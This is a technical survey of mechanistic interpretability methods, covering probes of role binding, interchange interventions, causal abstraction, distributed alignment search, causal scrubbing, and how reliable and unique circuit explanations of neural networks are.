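| What the probe could use | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
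|---|---|---|---|
| The full vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random subspace of matching size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Probes easily find the roles in the full vector, and removing the J-space part makes little difference. They find the roles no better in the J-space alone than in a random subspace. More flexible probes did not change this result.

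One further result looks like trouble for the TPR hypothesis. A probe trained on two pairs of people did worse than chance on the third pair, even with the full vector. But a TPR gives us no reason to expect it to work. Write *d* and *n* for the fillers "doctor" and "nurse", and *a* and *p* for the roles of the one who acts and the one acted on. The two possible sentences then differ by

(d⊗a + n⊗p) − (n⊗a + d⊗p) = (d − n)⊗(a − p)

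A linear probe learns to detect this difference. For a driver and a passenger, the first factor becomes "driver" minus "passenger", which may not resemble "doctor" minus "nurse". The probe can therefore fail on a new pair even if the model uses the same roles for everyone. This doesn't explain why accuracy fell below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to how the probes were set up.

They also tried to change the roles. They measured the log-odds of two answers to a question such as "Who treated someone?". In one example, the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" averaged 8.56 when the doctor did the treating and −1.69 when the lawyer did, a gap of 10.25. An edit that made the doctor the one treating should raise the log-odds a lot in sentences where the lawyer did the treating and little where the doctor already did, so the gap should shrink. An edit that only made the word "doctor"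 more likely would raise both numbers and leave the gap unchanged.

The edits changed the answers. On Gemma-3-12B, pushing in opposite directions moved the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random push moved them by −0.01. This was one of the study's positive controls, showing that the edits were strong enough to affect the output. But the edits had no more effect on the gap than the same kind of edit for a person who wasn't in the sentence. That is unsurprising, since the researchers fitted each direction to raise the score of one answer word over the other.

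A separate check of the editing method failed. Swapping the J-space components for two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the other word noticeably more likely, but its probability changed by less than 0.005 in all three models. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have been too weak to affect the binding.

A final experiment removed the ten most active J-space directions at one layer and compared the effect on questions about roles with the effect on questions about which person fits a professional description. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the person's own token lowered accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at 92%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The result held for three versions of the method. The removal caused no such damage in Qwen, or in Gemma-3-12B when done at the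 end of the sentence. At the person's token, Gemma-3-12B got worse at roles, but this comparison failed the study's own standard because the two kinds of question weren't equally hard for the model before the removal.

Dawlah and colleagues treat the large effect in Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive control because it shows that the test can detect a role for the J-space in binding. They conclude that the negative results in the other models are real. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since a test that works in one model may be too weak to detect the same role in another.

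The positive result also doesn't show that the J-space stores who did what. In both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", a left-to-right model has read only "The doctor" when it reaches "doctor", so its vector at that word can't yet record the doctor's role. Removing part of that vector must have disrupted something the model needed later to work out the roles.

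The study is compatible with the results of McCoy and colleagues, who approximate and edit the whole vector. The probes found the roles in the part of that vector outside the J-space, which is almost all of it. The definition of the J-space also makes this likely, because each of its directions stands for a single word. Adding a few of these directions gives a weighted list of words, and only the weights could distinguish "the doctor treated the lawyer" from "the lawyer treated the doctor". Neither study ran a direct test, which would be to split the edit that moves "clever" into parts inside and outside the J-space and see which part changes the answer.

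### Tags instead of roles

On a rival account, models mark which things belong together without giving them roles such as "subject". Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds one tag, a binding ID, to the vectors for "Alice" and "France", and another to the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand". The model would then identify where Bob lives by finding the country with the same tag as Bob.

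They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries. LLaMA-30b's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on the second, as expected if the model now matched each person with the other's country. When they swapped the tags of both the people and the countries, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Swaps with random vectors had almost no effect. Changing the encoded positions of the words made little difference, so the tags are not just positions in the text.

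In this account, a vector is the sum of a filler and a tag, with no multiplication. That is enough when each vector represents only one person or country. It would not be enough for the full-stop vectors, because a plain sum of several words and several tags doesn't record which word goes with which tag. So the two accounts may both be right, for different vectors. The TPR formula does not distinguish between them where a vector represents a single pair, because it can also express simple addition.

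Language models do not always use binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used another method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also used the content of the paired item and direct pointers to the answer.

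### The choice of roles and the later layers

In the experiments on GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves, writing a parser for each task to give the formula each item's role, such as whether a noun was the subject or which list a letter belonged to. They did this to separate the question of how a model stores structure from what structure it stores. They also used the same roles at every layer, although they think different layers probably store different things. As with the small networks, a good fit shows that the chosen roles include enough information, but the model may use a simpler set. The role-learning method that Soulos and colleagues applied to a recurrent network could reduce the need to choose roles by hand, but McCoy and colleagues did not try it on language models.

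We also don't know how the later layers use the roles. A model might unbind them, match tags or use some other procedure, and the edits don't show which. If we move "clever" in every vector that records it, and GPT-OSS responds as it would to the other sentence, we know that the edited vectors contain the information needed for that response. To find out whether the model computes with roles, researchers would have to identify the step that takes "object adjective" as its input, and check that the same step works for "clever", "polite" and adjectives they had not used to find it.

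## A network that compares two equalities: swapping internal states

It is easier to find the step that uses a piece of information in a network so small that researchers can propose its whole algorithm in advance. One example is a network trained on the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives four objects, x1 to x4, and has to output whether

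(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if exactly one matches. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D give true, while A, B, C, C gives false.

The obvious algorithm compares x1 with x2 to get "left", compares x3 with x4 to get "right", and then compares left with right. A network could also answer correctly every time without computing left or right.

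### Two false runs that make a true one

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a base input but replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a source input. Suppose the proposed algorithm is correct and we have found the part of the state that stores *left*.

| Run | Left | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
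| Source: D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
| Base, with left taken from the source | false | false | true |

The output is false on both inputs but has to become true after the swap. If we copied nothing, it would stay false. If we copied a whole layer, the rest of the network would run as it does on the source, and the output would also be false. We get true only if the copied state contains the value of left but not the value of right.

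Reading `left` from the activations with a probe is weaker evidence than a successful swap. The activations may encode `left` without it affecting the output, as in the addition network with an unused unit. A flexible probe could also compute `left` itself from activations that encode only x1 and x2. For the swap to work, the rest of the network has to use the copied state as the algorithm would.

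In 2021, Geiger and colleagues compared evidence from probes and swaps in BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge how one sentence relates to another. Their proposed algorithm finds how matching phrases in the two sentences relate, then combines these relations step by step. Probes could detect the relation between the sentences' objects (such as "bread" and "fresh bread") at nearly every location they tried, but swapping internal states had the predicted effect at only a few.

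Importance scores also don't show the difference. In another example from the paper, a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 using one unit for 3 + 4 and another for 5 + 2. The integrated gradients method gives both units a score of 7, although they add different numbers.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Causal abstraction makes this kind of matching precise. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and τ a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention I that has a translation,

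τ(L_I(x)) = H_τ(I)(τ(x))

On the left side of the equality, we run the network with the intervention and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm. The two results must be equal.

The abstraction is constructive if each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that we can always build such an abstraction in three steps. We drop the neurons that don't correspond to any variable in the algorithm, merge each remaining group into one variable, and then merge values that the algorithm treats alike. For example, a group might take many different values when two objects differ, and the third step merges them all into "unequal".

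They illustrate this with a network for the equality task whose weights they chose by hand. Four neurons in its first hidden layer represent left and four represent right. Three possible shapes in four places give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping one variable and 531,441 combinations for swapping both from separate sources. They checked all of these in code and confirmed that the algorithm abstracts the network.

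Trained networks rarely match this well, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the rate at which the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. Using sources that differ from the base makes IIA a test of explanatory rather than behavioural faithfulness.

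The states in these swaps all come from real inputs. The 2025 paper contrasts this with steering, which can push a network into states that no input produces. A part of the network might have the same value on every input and still affect the output when someone changes that value. Such a part is useful for controlling the network, but it doesn't help the network tell inputs apart, and swapping it between inputs would have no effect.

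### Finding the right directions

Early studies tested fixed locations. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) considered 36 vectors inside BERT, each at one token position in one layer. The 2021 study also swapped whole vectors of this kind. Both studies assumed that a variable occupies its own set of neurons.

A small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how this assumption can fail. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output true only if both are 1. Its hidden neurons hold

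h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and it outputs true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs.

Suppose we guess that h1 stands for x1. If the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 1, replacing the base's x1 with the source's should make both inputs 1, so the output should be true. But when we copy the source's h1, which is 0.60, into the base run, where h2 is 0.94, the sum is 1.54 and the output is false.

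The network's weights rotate the pair (x1, x2) by 20 degrees, which keeps the two inputs separate, but not in separate neurons. Rotating the hidden vector back gives x1 as the first coordinate and x2 as the second. We can then replace only the first coordinate and rotate the vector forward again. This gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the output is true.

In this example we can read the rotation from the weights. For larger networks, the 2023 paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it:

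1. Train the network on the task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a layer, and choose how many coordinates to reserve for each variable of the algorithm.
3. Draw base and source inputs at random, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
4. Multiply the network's hidden vectors by a rotation matrix R, replace the reserved coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
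5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat.

The loss adds up, over all the sampled swaps,

CE(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap)

where CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Only R changes during the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates, with some coordinates left over for activity that does not affect behaviour.

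Learning R avoids searching through the about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and DAS took less than ten minutes on the equality task. With DAS, researchers still have to try different numbers of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed that step by learning a mask that determines how many coordinates to assign to each variable.

### Layer by layer

The 2023 paper trained networks with three hidden layers on the equality task, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects they had never seen. It then compared three algorithms. The first computes both equalities, the second computes only the left equality and does everything else in a single final step, and the third copies x1 and leaves the comparisons to the final step. All three solve the task, so we can't tell them apart from the networks' outputs.

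| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 16 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 16 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copy of x1 | 16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities | 32 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Left equality only | 32 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Copy of x1 | 32 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

These are IIA scores with half of a layer's coordinates reserved for each variable, and guessing would score 0.50. The scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of three attempts and was measured on the data used to fit the rotation. Even so, the difference in layer 1 is large. The best alignment of whole neurons that the researchers found for both equalities scored only 0.73.

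Left equality scored only 0.90 because the search must have missed better coordinates, not because this algorithm fits less well. If swapping left and right works essentially every time, then swapping left alone also works, and the two algorithms make the same predictions about those swaps. The coordinates found for left in the top row would therefore have scored close to 1.00 in the second row too. Because the search can miss such coordinates, a DAS score is only a lower bound on how well an algorithm can fit. Both algorithms can also describe the same network, since any network that computes both equalities also computes the left one.

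The later layers are harder to interpret. A natural explanation is that the network combines left and right into the answer soon after the first layer. If a layer holds only the answer, no swap between two inputs whose answers are both false can produce true. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with new networks and also found that linear maps (which include rotations) worked much less well in later layers. In their networks the sharp drop came at the third layer, so its location probably depends on the network. The drop disappears if the alignment map can be non-linear.

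The low score means that the search found no coordinates that the rest of the network uses as a copy of x1. It doesn't show that the information is missing. The score for the copy of x1 stayed near 0.50 in the repeat as well, yet Sutter and colleagues found signs that the hidden states still encode x1.

### Equality, or a record of two words

Coordinates can score highly for left without storing it. If they stored x1 and x2 themselves, and later layers compared the two, swapping the coordinates would still change left exactly as the algorithm predicts. To check for this, the 2023 paper fitted a second rotation inside the coordinates that stood for left and looked for a part that stood for x1. The best score was 0.51, so the network does not seem to store the two objects themselves in those coordinates.

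The same check gave the opposite result for a version of BERT trained to tell whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the changed words have the right relation (a taxi is a car) and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, DAS found coordinates for both variables with an IIA of 1.00.

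But the coordinates for the relation split almost perfectly into smaller parts representing the individual words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT was apparently storing "taxi" and "car" rather than the fact that one implies the other. A researcher who relied on the perfect score alone would have concluded that the comparison happens earlier in the network than it does.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that the equality networks, by contrast, encode an abstract relation. This conclusion is a little stronger than their check supports, because the check only rules out a stored copy of x1. For example, the network might record how far apart the two objects are and treat any distance above zero as "unequal", and swaps would give the same outputs as if it stored only whether the objects are equal.

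### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by changing everything that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right and checking that the output stays the same. It keeps the value of a variable fixed, whereas an interchange intervention changes the value and checks that the output changes to match.

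We start again with the base A, A, B, C. We replace the state for left with one from a random input whose first pair also matches, such as G, G, H, K. We replace the state for right with one from a random input whose second pair also doesn't match. Any other activations come from inputs chosen at random. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still false. The full method does this for every connection in the network, working back from the output, and then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

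Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied the method to a small transformer that classifies whether a string of brackets is balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The researchers had already worked out by hand what they thought each part did. They measured the share of the loss recovered, where 100% means that the scrubbed model does as well as the original and 0% means that it does no better than if its outputs were shuffled among the inputs. The broad claims held up well, with 88–93% of the loss recovered.

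Some of the more detailed hypotheses did worse, and their percentages are easy to misread. One recovered 72% of the loss but left the classifier with a loss of 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have had a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed classifier did worse than that because it was very confident, and confident mistakes greatly increase cross-entropy loss. For that reason, the researchers still considered the explanation meaningful. But the percentage measures improvement over confidently wrong answers, so 72% can still be a poor result.

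Causal scrubbing also has trouble detecting hypotheses with too much detail. Suppose someone claims that the state for left records exactly which objects x1 and x2 are. The test would replace that state only with states from inputs that have the same x1 and x2. The output would not change, so the claim would pass even if the network had kept only whether the two match. Swapping x1 alone would expose the mistake.

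Geiger and colleagues explain the difference formally in their 2025 paper. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs to draw states from, and never intervenes on it. It can therefore show that the proposed parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network.

### Matching answers and matching mechanisms

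Even when every swap gives the predicted output, the swaps only compare the outputs of certain experiments. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call these experiments queries, such as "What is the output on this input?" or "What is the output on this input if left is set to false?" An ordinary abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree, after translation, on a chosen set of queries.

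Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger, component-level abstraction. Each box c in the algorithm's diagram must correspond to a piece of the network's diagram, π(c), such that

c∘τ = τ∘π(c)

In words, translating the inputs and then applying the algorithm's box gives the same result as running the matching piece of the network and then translating its output. The piece's inputs and outputs must match those of the box. For causal models, this is called mechanism-level abstraction.

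We can build a network that meets the ordinary condition but not the stronger one. Suppose one unit computes left, another computes right, and two further units, u and v, both copy the same number from x1. Let e be 1 if left and right are equal and 0 if they are not. The network's last step computes

output = e + u − v

where 1 means true and 0 means false. On every input, u and v are equal and cancel out, so the output is correct. They also cancel if we set left, right or both to any values we like. The network therefore agrees with the algorithm on every query about left and right, and its IIA is 1.

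But the algorithm's last box has only two inputs, left and right, while the network's last step has four. No part of the network computes the output from left and right alone. If left and right differ and we raise u by 1, the output becomes 1 instead of 0. The explanation doesn't cover this change because it has no variable for u.

An explanation can reasonably ignore u and v as long as they stay equal, since they then make no difference in practice. But further training might change one and not the other, and the explanation would then fail without warning. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often ordinary abstractions also meet the stronger condition. For claims about how each part works, their condition is a better test than comparing outputs.

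### What a score of 0.9 means

An IIA of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm is 90% right, because the score depends on which swaps the researchers chose. Swapping a state that the network ignores leaves the output unchanged, which counts as a success whenever the algorithm also predicts no change. On the equality task, the source and base have the same left value about half the time, so an ignored state scores about 0.5.

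Suppose that every swap that should leave the output alone does so. If half of the swaps should change the output, an overall score of 0.9 means that 80% of those swaps had the right effect, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If only a fifth should change the output, a useless state scores 0.8, and a score of 0.9 means that half of those swaps had the right effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by separately reporting results for the swaps that should change the output, as Geiger and colleagues did for some of their 2021 results.

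The average also doesn't show which inputs fail. If the same 5% of inputs fail in every swap, whether as base or as source, and all other swaps succeed, the IIA is about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the algorithm is exactly right for the other 95% of inputs. The same IIA could also come from scattered failures, where every input fails with some partners. There may then be no large group of inputs for which the algorithm is exactly right.

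The early BERT studies looked for such groups. The 2021 study took 1,000 sentence pairs, ran a million swaps between them for each location and each variable, and searched for the largest set in which every swap worked in both directions. The 2020 study found four sets this way, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Such a set supports a more precise claim than an average does, but the claim applies only to the examples in the set, and someone still has to work out what those examples have in common.

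Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allow the algorithm to depend on the input. A network might compute left first on some inputs and right first on others, so no single simple algorithm would score well on all of them. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, which they had further trained on two toy tasks. Combinations of simple algorithms were more faithful than any one of them. They could raise the IIA by explaining fewer inputs, or explain more inputs at a lower IIA, so reporting the IIA together with the share of inputs explained is more honest than reporting the IIA alone. With enough algorithms to choose from, some combination will fit by chance, so the rule that assigns algorithms to inputs needs testing on new inputs.

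The 2025 paper on causal abstraction treats faithfulness as a family of measures. Anyone reporting a score has to choose how to compare two outcomes, which interventions to sample and how often, and how to summarise the results. IIA checks whether the outcomes match exactly and averages the results. A safety case might instead use the worst result, because a dangerous outcome on one intervention in a thousand would barely change the average.

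Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds margins of error to such scores. The simplest version applies when researchers fix the number of swaps, n, in advance. With 95% confidence, the true score is then within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps, this is about 0.04, so a measured IIA of 0.90 could really be 0.86. Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes this formula too optimistic. Asiaee's simplest correction for that widens the margin to about 0.09. A more refined method, which takes account of how much the results vary, typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to establish the same minimum score.

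Asiaee's experiments also show how much the results depend on the choice of swaps. The original network recognised handwritten digits and had a layer of 512 units, and the simplified versions kept only some of these units. The swaps replaced the value of each kept unit with some probability, in both the original and the simplified network. The score was how often the two networks then gave the same answer.

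| Units kept | Score when swapping 10% of them | Score when swapping 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| The 256 that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| 256 chosen at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Even a random half of the units easily scores above 0.9 when the swaps are mild, but none of the simplified versions in the study does when the swaps are severe. A score therefore means almost nothing without a description of the swaps, and a fair comparison needs a deliberately poor explanation as a baseline.

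Asiaee notes that a margin of error covers only the chosen measure and the chosen swaps, and does not settle whether the explanation describes the real mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one algorithm can fit the same network. More data of the same kind also cannot show the effect of an intervention that nobody tried. In the network that computes e + u − v, swaps of left and right never make u differ from v, so enough of them would certify a score as close to 1 as anyone wanted.

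## Small Boolean networks: several decompositions of one network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. More than 45,000 explanations of this network passed the tests.

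### One function, two formulas

We can compute XOR in at least two ways:

- either-not-both: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- only-one: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the intermediate values are:

| a, b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
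| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The either-not-both formula has the same intermediate values on 0, 1 as on 1, 0. The only-one formula has the same intermediate values on 0, 0 as on 1, 1.

Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish these formulas. Both give false on the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1. With 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, copying the source's value of a OR b into the base run of the either-not-both formula gives 1 AND NOT 0, which is true. No swap between these inputs changes anything in the only-one formula. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, copying the value of b AND NOT a in the only-one formula gives 0 OR 0, which is false, while no swap in the either-not-both formula has any effect.

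But these swaps answer the question only if we know where in the network to make them. Suppose the first layer of a network computes p = a OR b and q = a AND b, and keeps a copy of a. The second layer has two units. One is on when p is true, q is false and a is true, and the other is on when p is true, q is false and a is false. The output is true if either unit is on.

On real inputs, the second-layer units compute a AND NOT b and b AND NOT a, so swapping them always has the effect the only-one formula predicts. The output is true exactly when p is true and q is false, so swapping p and q always has the effect the either-not-both formula predicts. Both formulas have an IIA of 1, and each correctly describes a different layer.

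### Where first or what first

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two search orders. In "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that performs the task by itself. Méloux and colleagues tested each candidate circuit by removing everything outside it, and called the circuit perfect if it still gave the right answer on all the test data. They then labelled each neuron in a perfect circuit with a logic gate such as AND. Each gate had to match what its neuron computes, as in Lorenz and Tull's component-level abstraction.

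In "what-then-where", researchers start with a formula and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A placement of these values in neurons is perfect if its IIA is 1 for every variable. Méloux and colleagues counted only what they call minimal placements.

For the XOR network, the where-then-what search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total. In the reverse, what-then-where search, the researchers tried only two formulas. Both had perfect placements, 159 in total. In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 XOR formulas with up to three levels of gates, and four passed, with 12 placements in total.

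The explanations differ less than one might conclude from these numbers. All four formulas that passed in the second network are built from a OR b and a AND b, and none uses a AND NOT b. Two of them use the same neurons for the same distinctions, with "true" and "false" reversed in the labels.

The paper's list of 24 labellings for one circuit shows where other duplicates come from. One first-layer neuron has a high activation when neither input is true, a middling one when one is, and a low one when both are. The neuron means "neither" if we draw the line between true and false above the middle level, and "not both" if we draw it below. The neuron roughly counts the true inputs, but the search allowed only two-valued labels, so one three-valued neuron produced two interpretations.

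Other labellings in the list differ only in cases that no real input produces. For instance, a second-layer neuron is labelled "not both OR neither" in one and "not both" in another. These labels differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which is logically impossible. An intervention could create that combination by setting one neuron as if both inputs were true and the other as if neither were, and so distinguish between the two labels.

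### More neurons, more tasks

Larger networks had many more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise found that once a network is large enough for its task, extra size adds redundancy.

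By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four and did not change significantly after that.

A theorem by Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, suggests why size and difficulty have opposite effects. If the activations of two networks match, up to a linear map, in two successive layers, then under some further conditions at least a fraction m/d of the units in the earlier layer must match one to one. Here d is the layer's width, and m is the smallest number of units with which the layer can do its part of the task. If the task needs 60 units, every unit in a layer of 60 must match, but in a layer of 600 the theorem guarantees a match for only 10%. A harder task increases the guaranteed fraction by raising m, while spare neurons reduce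 it by raising d. The theorem compares two networks, not two explanations of one network, so it supports the pattern only by analogy.

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "After Paula and Omar arrived, Omar handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Paula". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both got every example right. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues argue that alternatives are unavoidable because the number of possible circuits grows quickly with a model's depth and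 width.

They tested each circuit with all other connections set to zero, which shows that the circuit can do the task but not that the full model relies on it. Another of their experiments suggests that the model is less flexible than the circuits imply. Removing any one of three chosen connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, so the model's many other circuits did not make up for the loss.

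Swaps can rule out many more candidates when combined with a demand for the smallest set. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models that differ only in their random seed. Each has 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They looked for the fewest heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, reliably changed the answer to match that prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five models each needed two, and in each of them exactly one pair was enough. This result establishes where the information is, but not what the heads compute.

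Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found more alternatives when a model was unsure. The questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only slightly favoured the right answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. The same was true in 4 of the 13 cases where the model had favoured it strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

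### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that showing which algorithm a network runs requires evidence that excludes the alternatives. Even if several explanations pass the tests, there may still be a fact about which algorithm it runs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes identifiability as a question of what the evidence can recover, not of what exists.

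A pragmatist can accept several explanations if they all predict and control the network equally well. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the pragmatic view, but asks researchers to report the whole set of explanations that fit rather than an arbitrary one.

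*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a sequence-copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, since it found them in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

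Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis instead of the words, running thousands of combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Of the 7,561 that produced a circuit, 41% supported the claim that a widely distributed set of parts, mostly in the early layers, produces the behaviour. Another 28% supported the contradictory claim that a small set in the late layers produces it. The circuits also behaved differently, so the conflict isn't just a matter of wording. But under one of the four quality measures, a circuit passed in almost every case, so some of these circuits may be bad explanations. The study covers only one model and one task.

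The remaining option is to add conditions until one explanation is left. Simplicity is the obvious condition to add, but which explanation is simplest can depend on how we count gates. The either-not-both formula has four gates and the only-one formula has five, but if we don't count NOT as a gate, both have three. Description length also depends on the choice of code. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so preferring simplicity couldn't help us choose between them.

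Méloux and colleagues see more promise in coverage, which requires an explanation to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. In the hand-built network above, neither formula would count as a complete explanation, because each ignores a layer, but an account that included both steps would. Requiring coverage can thus combine explanations that seem to compete, which requiring simplicity cannot do. However, coverage is much harder to achieve in a large model.

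### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first writing that interpretation down. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition removes some of the duplicates in the XOR counts. Two formulas that differ only in which value is labelled "true" have the same implementations if that relabelling is allowed. The either-not-both and only-one formulas remain distinct if each variable must have its own neuron, because a network with only p and q in its hidden layer implements the first formula but not the second.

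Nobody can collect every implementation, so Sun and Toneva approximate the definition with a test they call Congruity. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time. Each of n rounds has two such comparisons, one starting from each network, and the score is

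1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer. An even split gives s = n and a score of 1. If its own variant is always closer, s = 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

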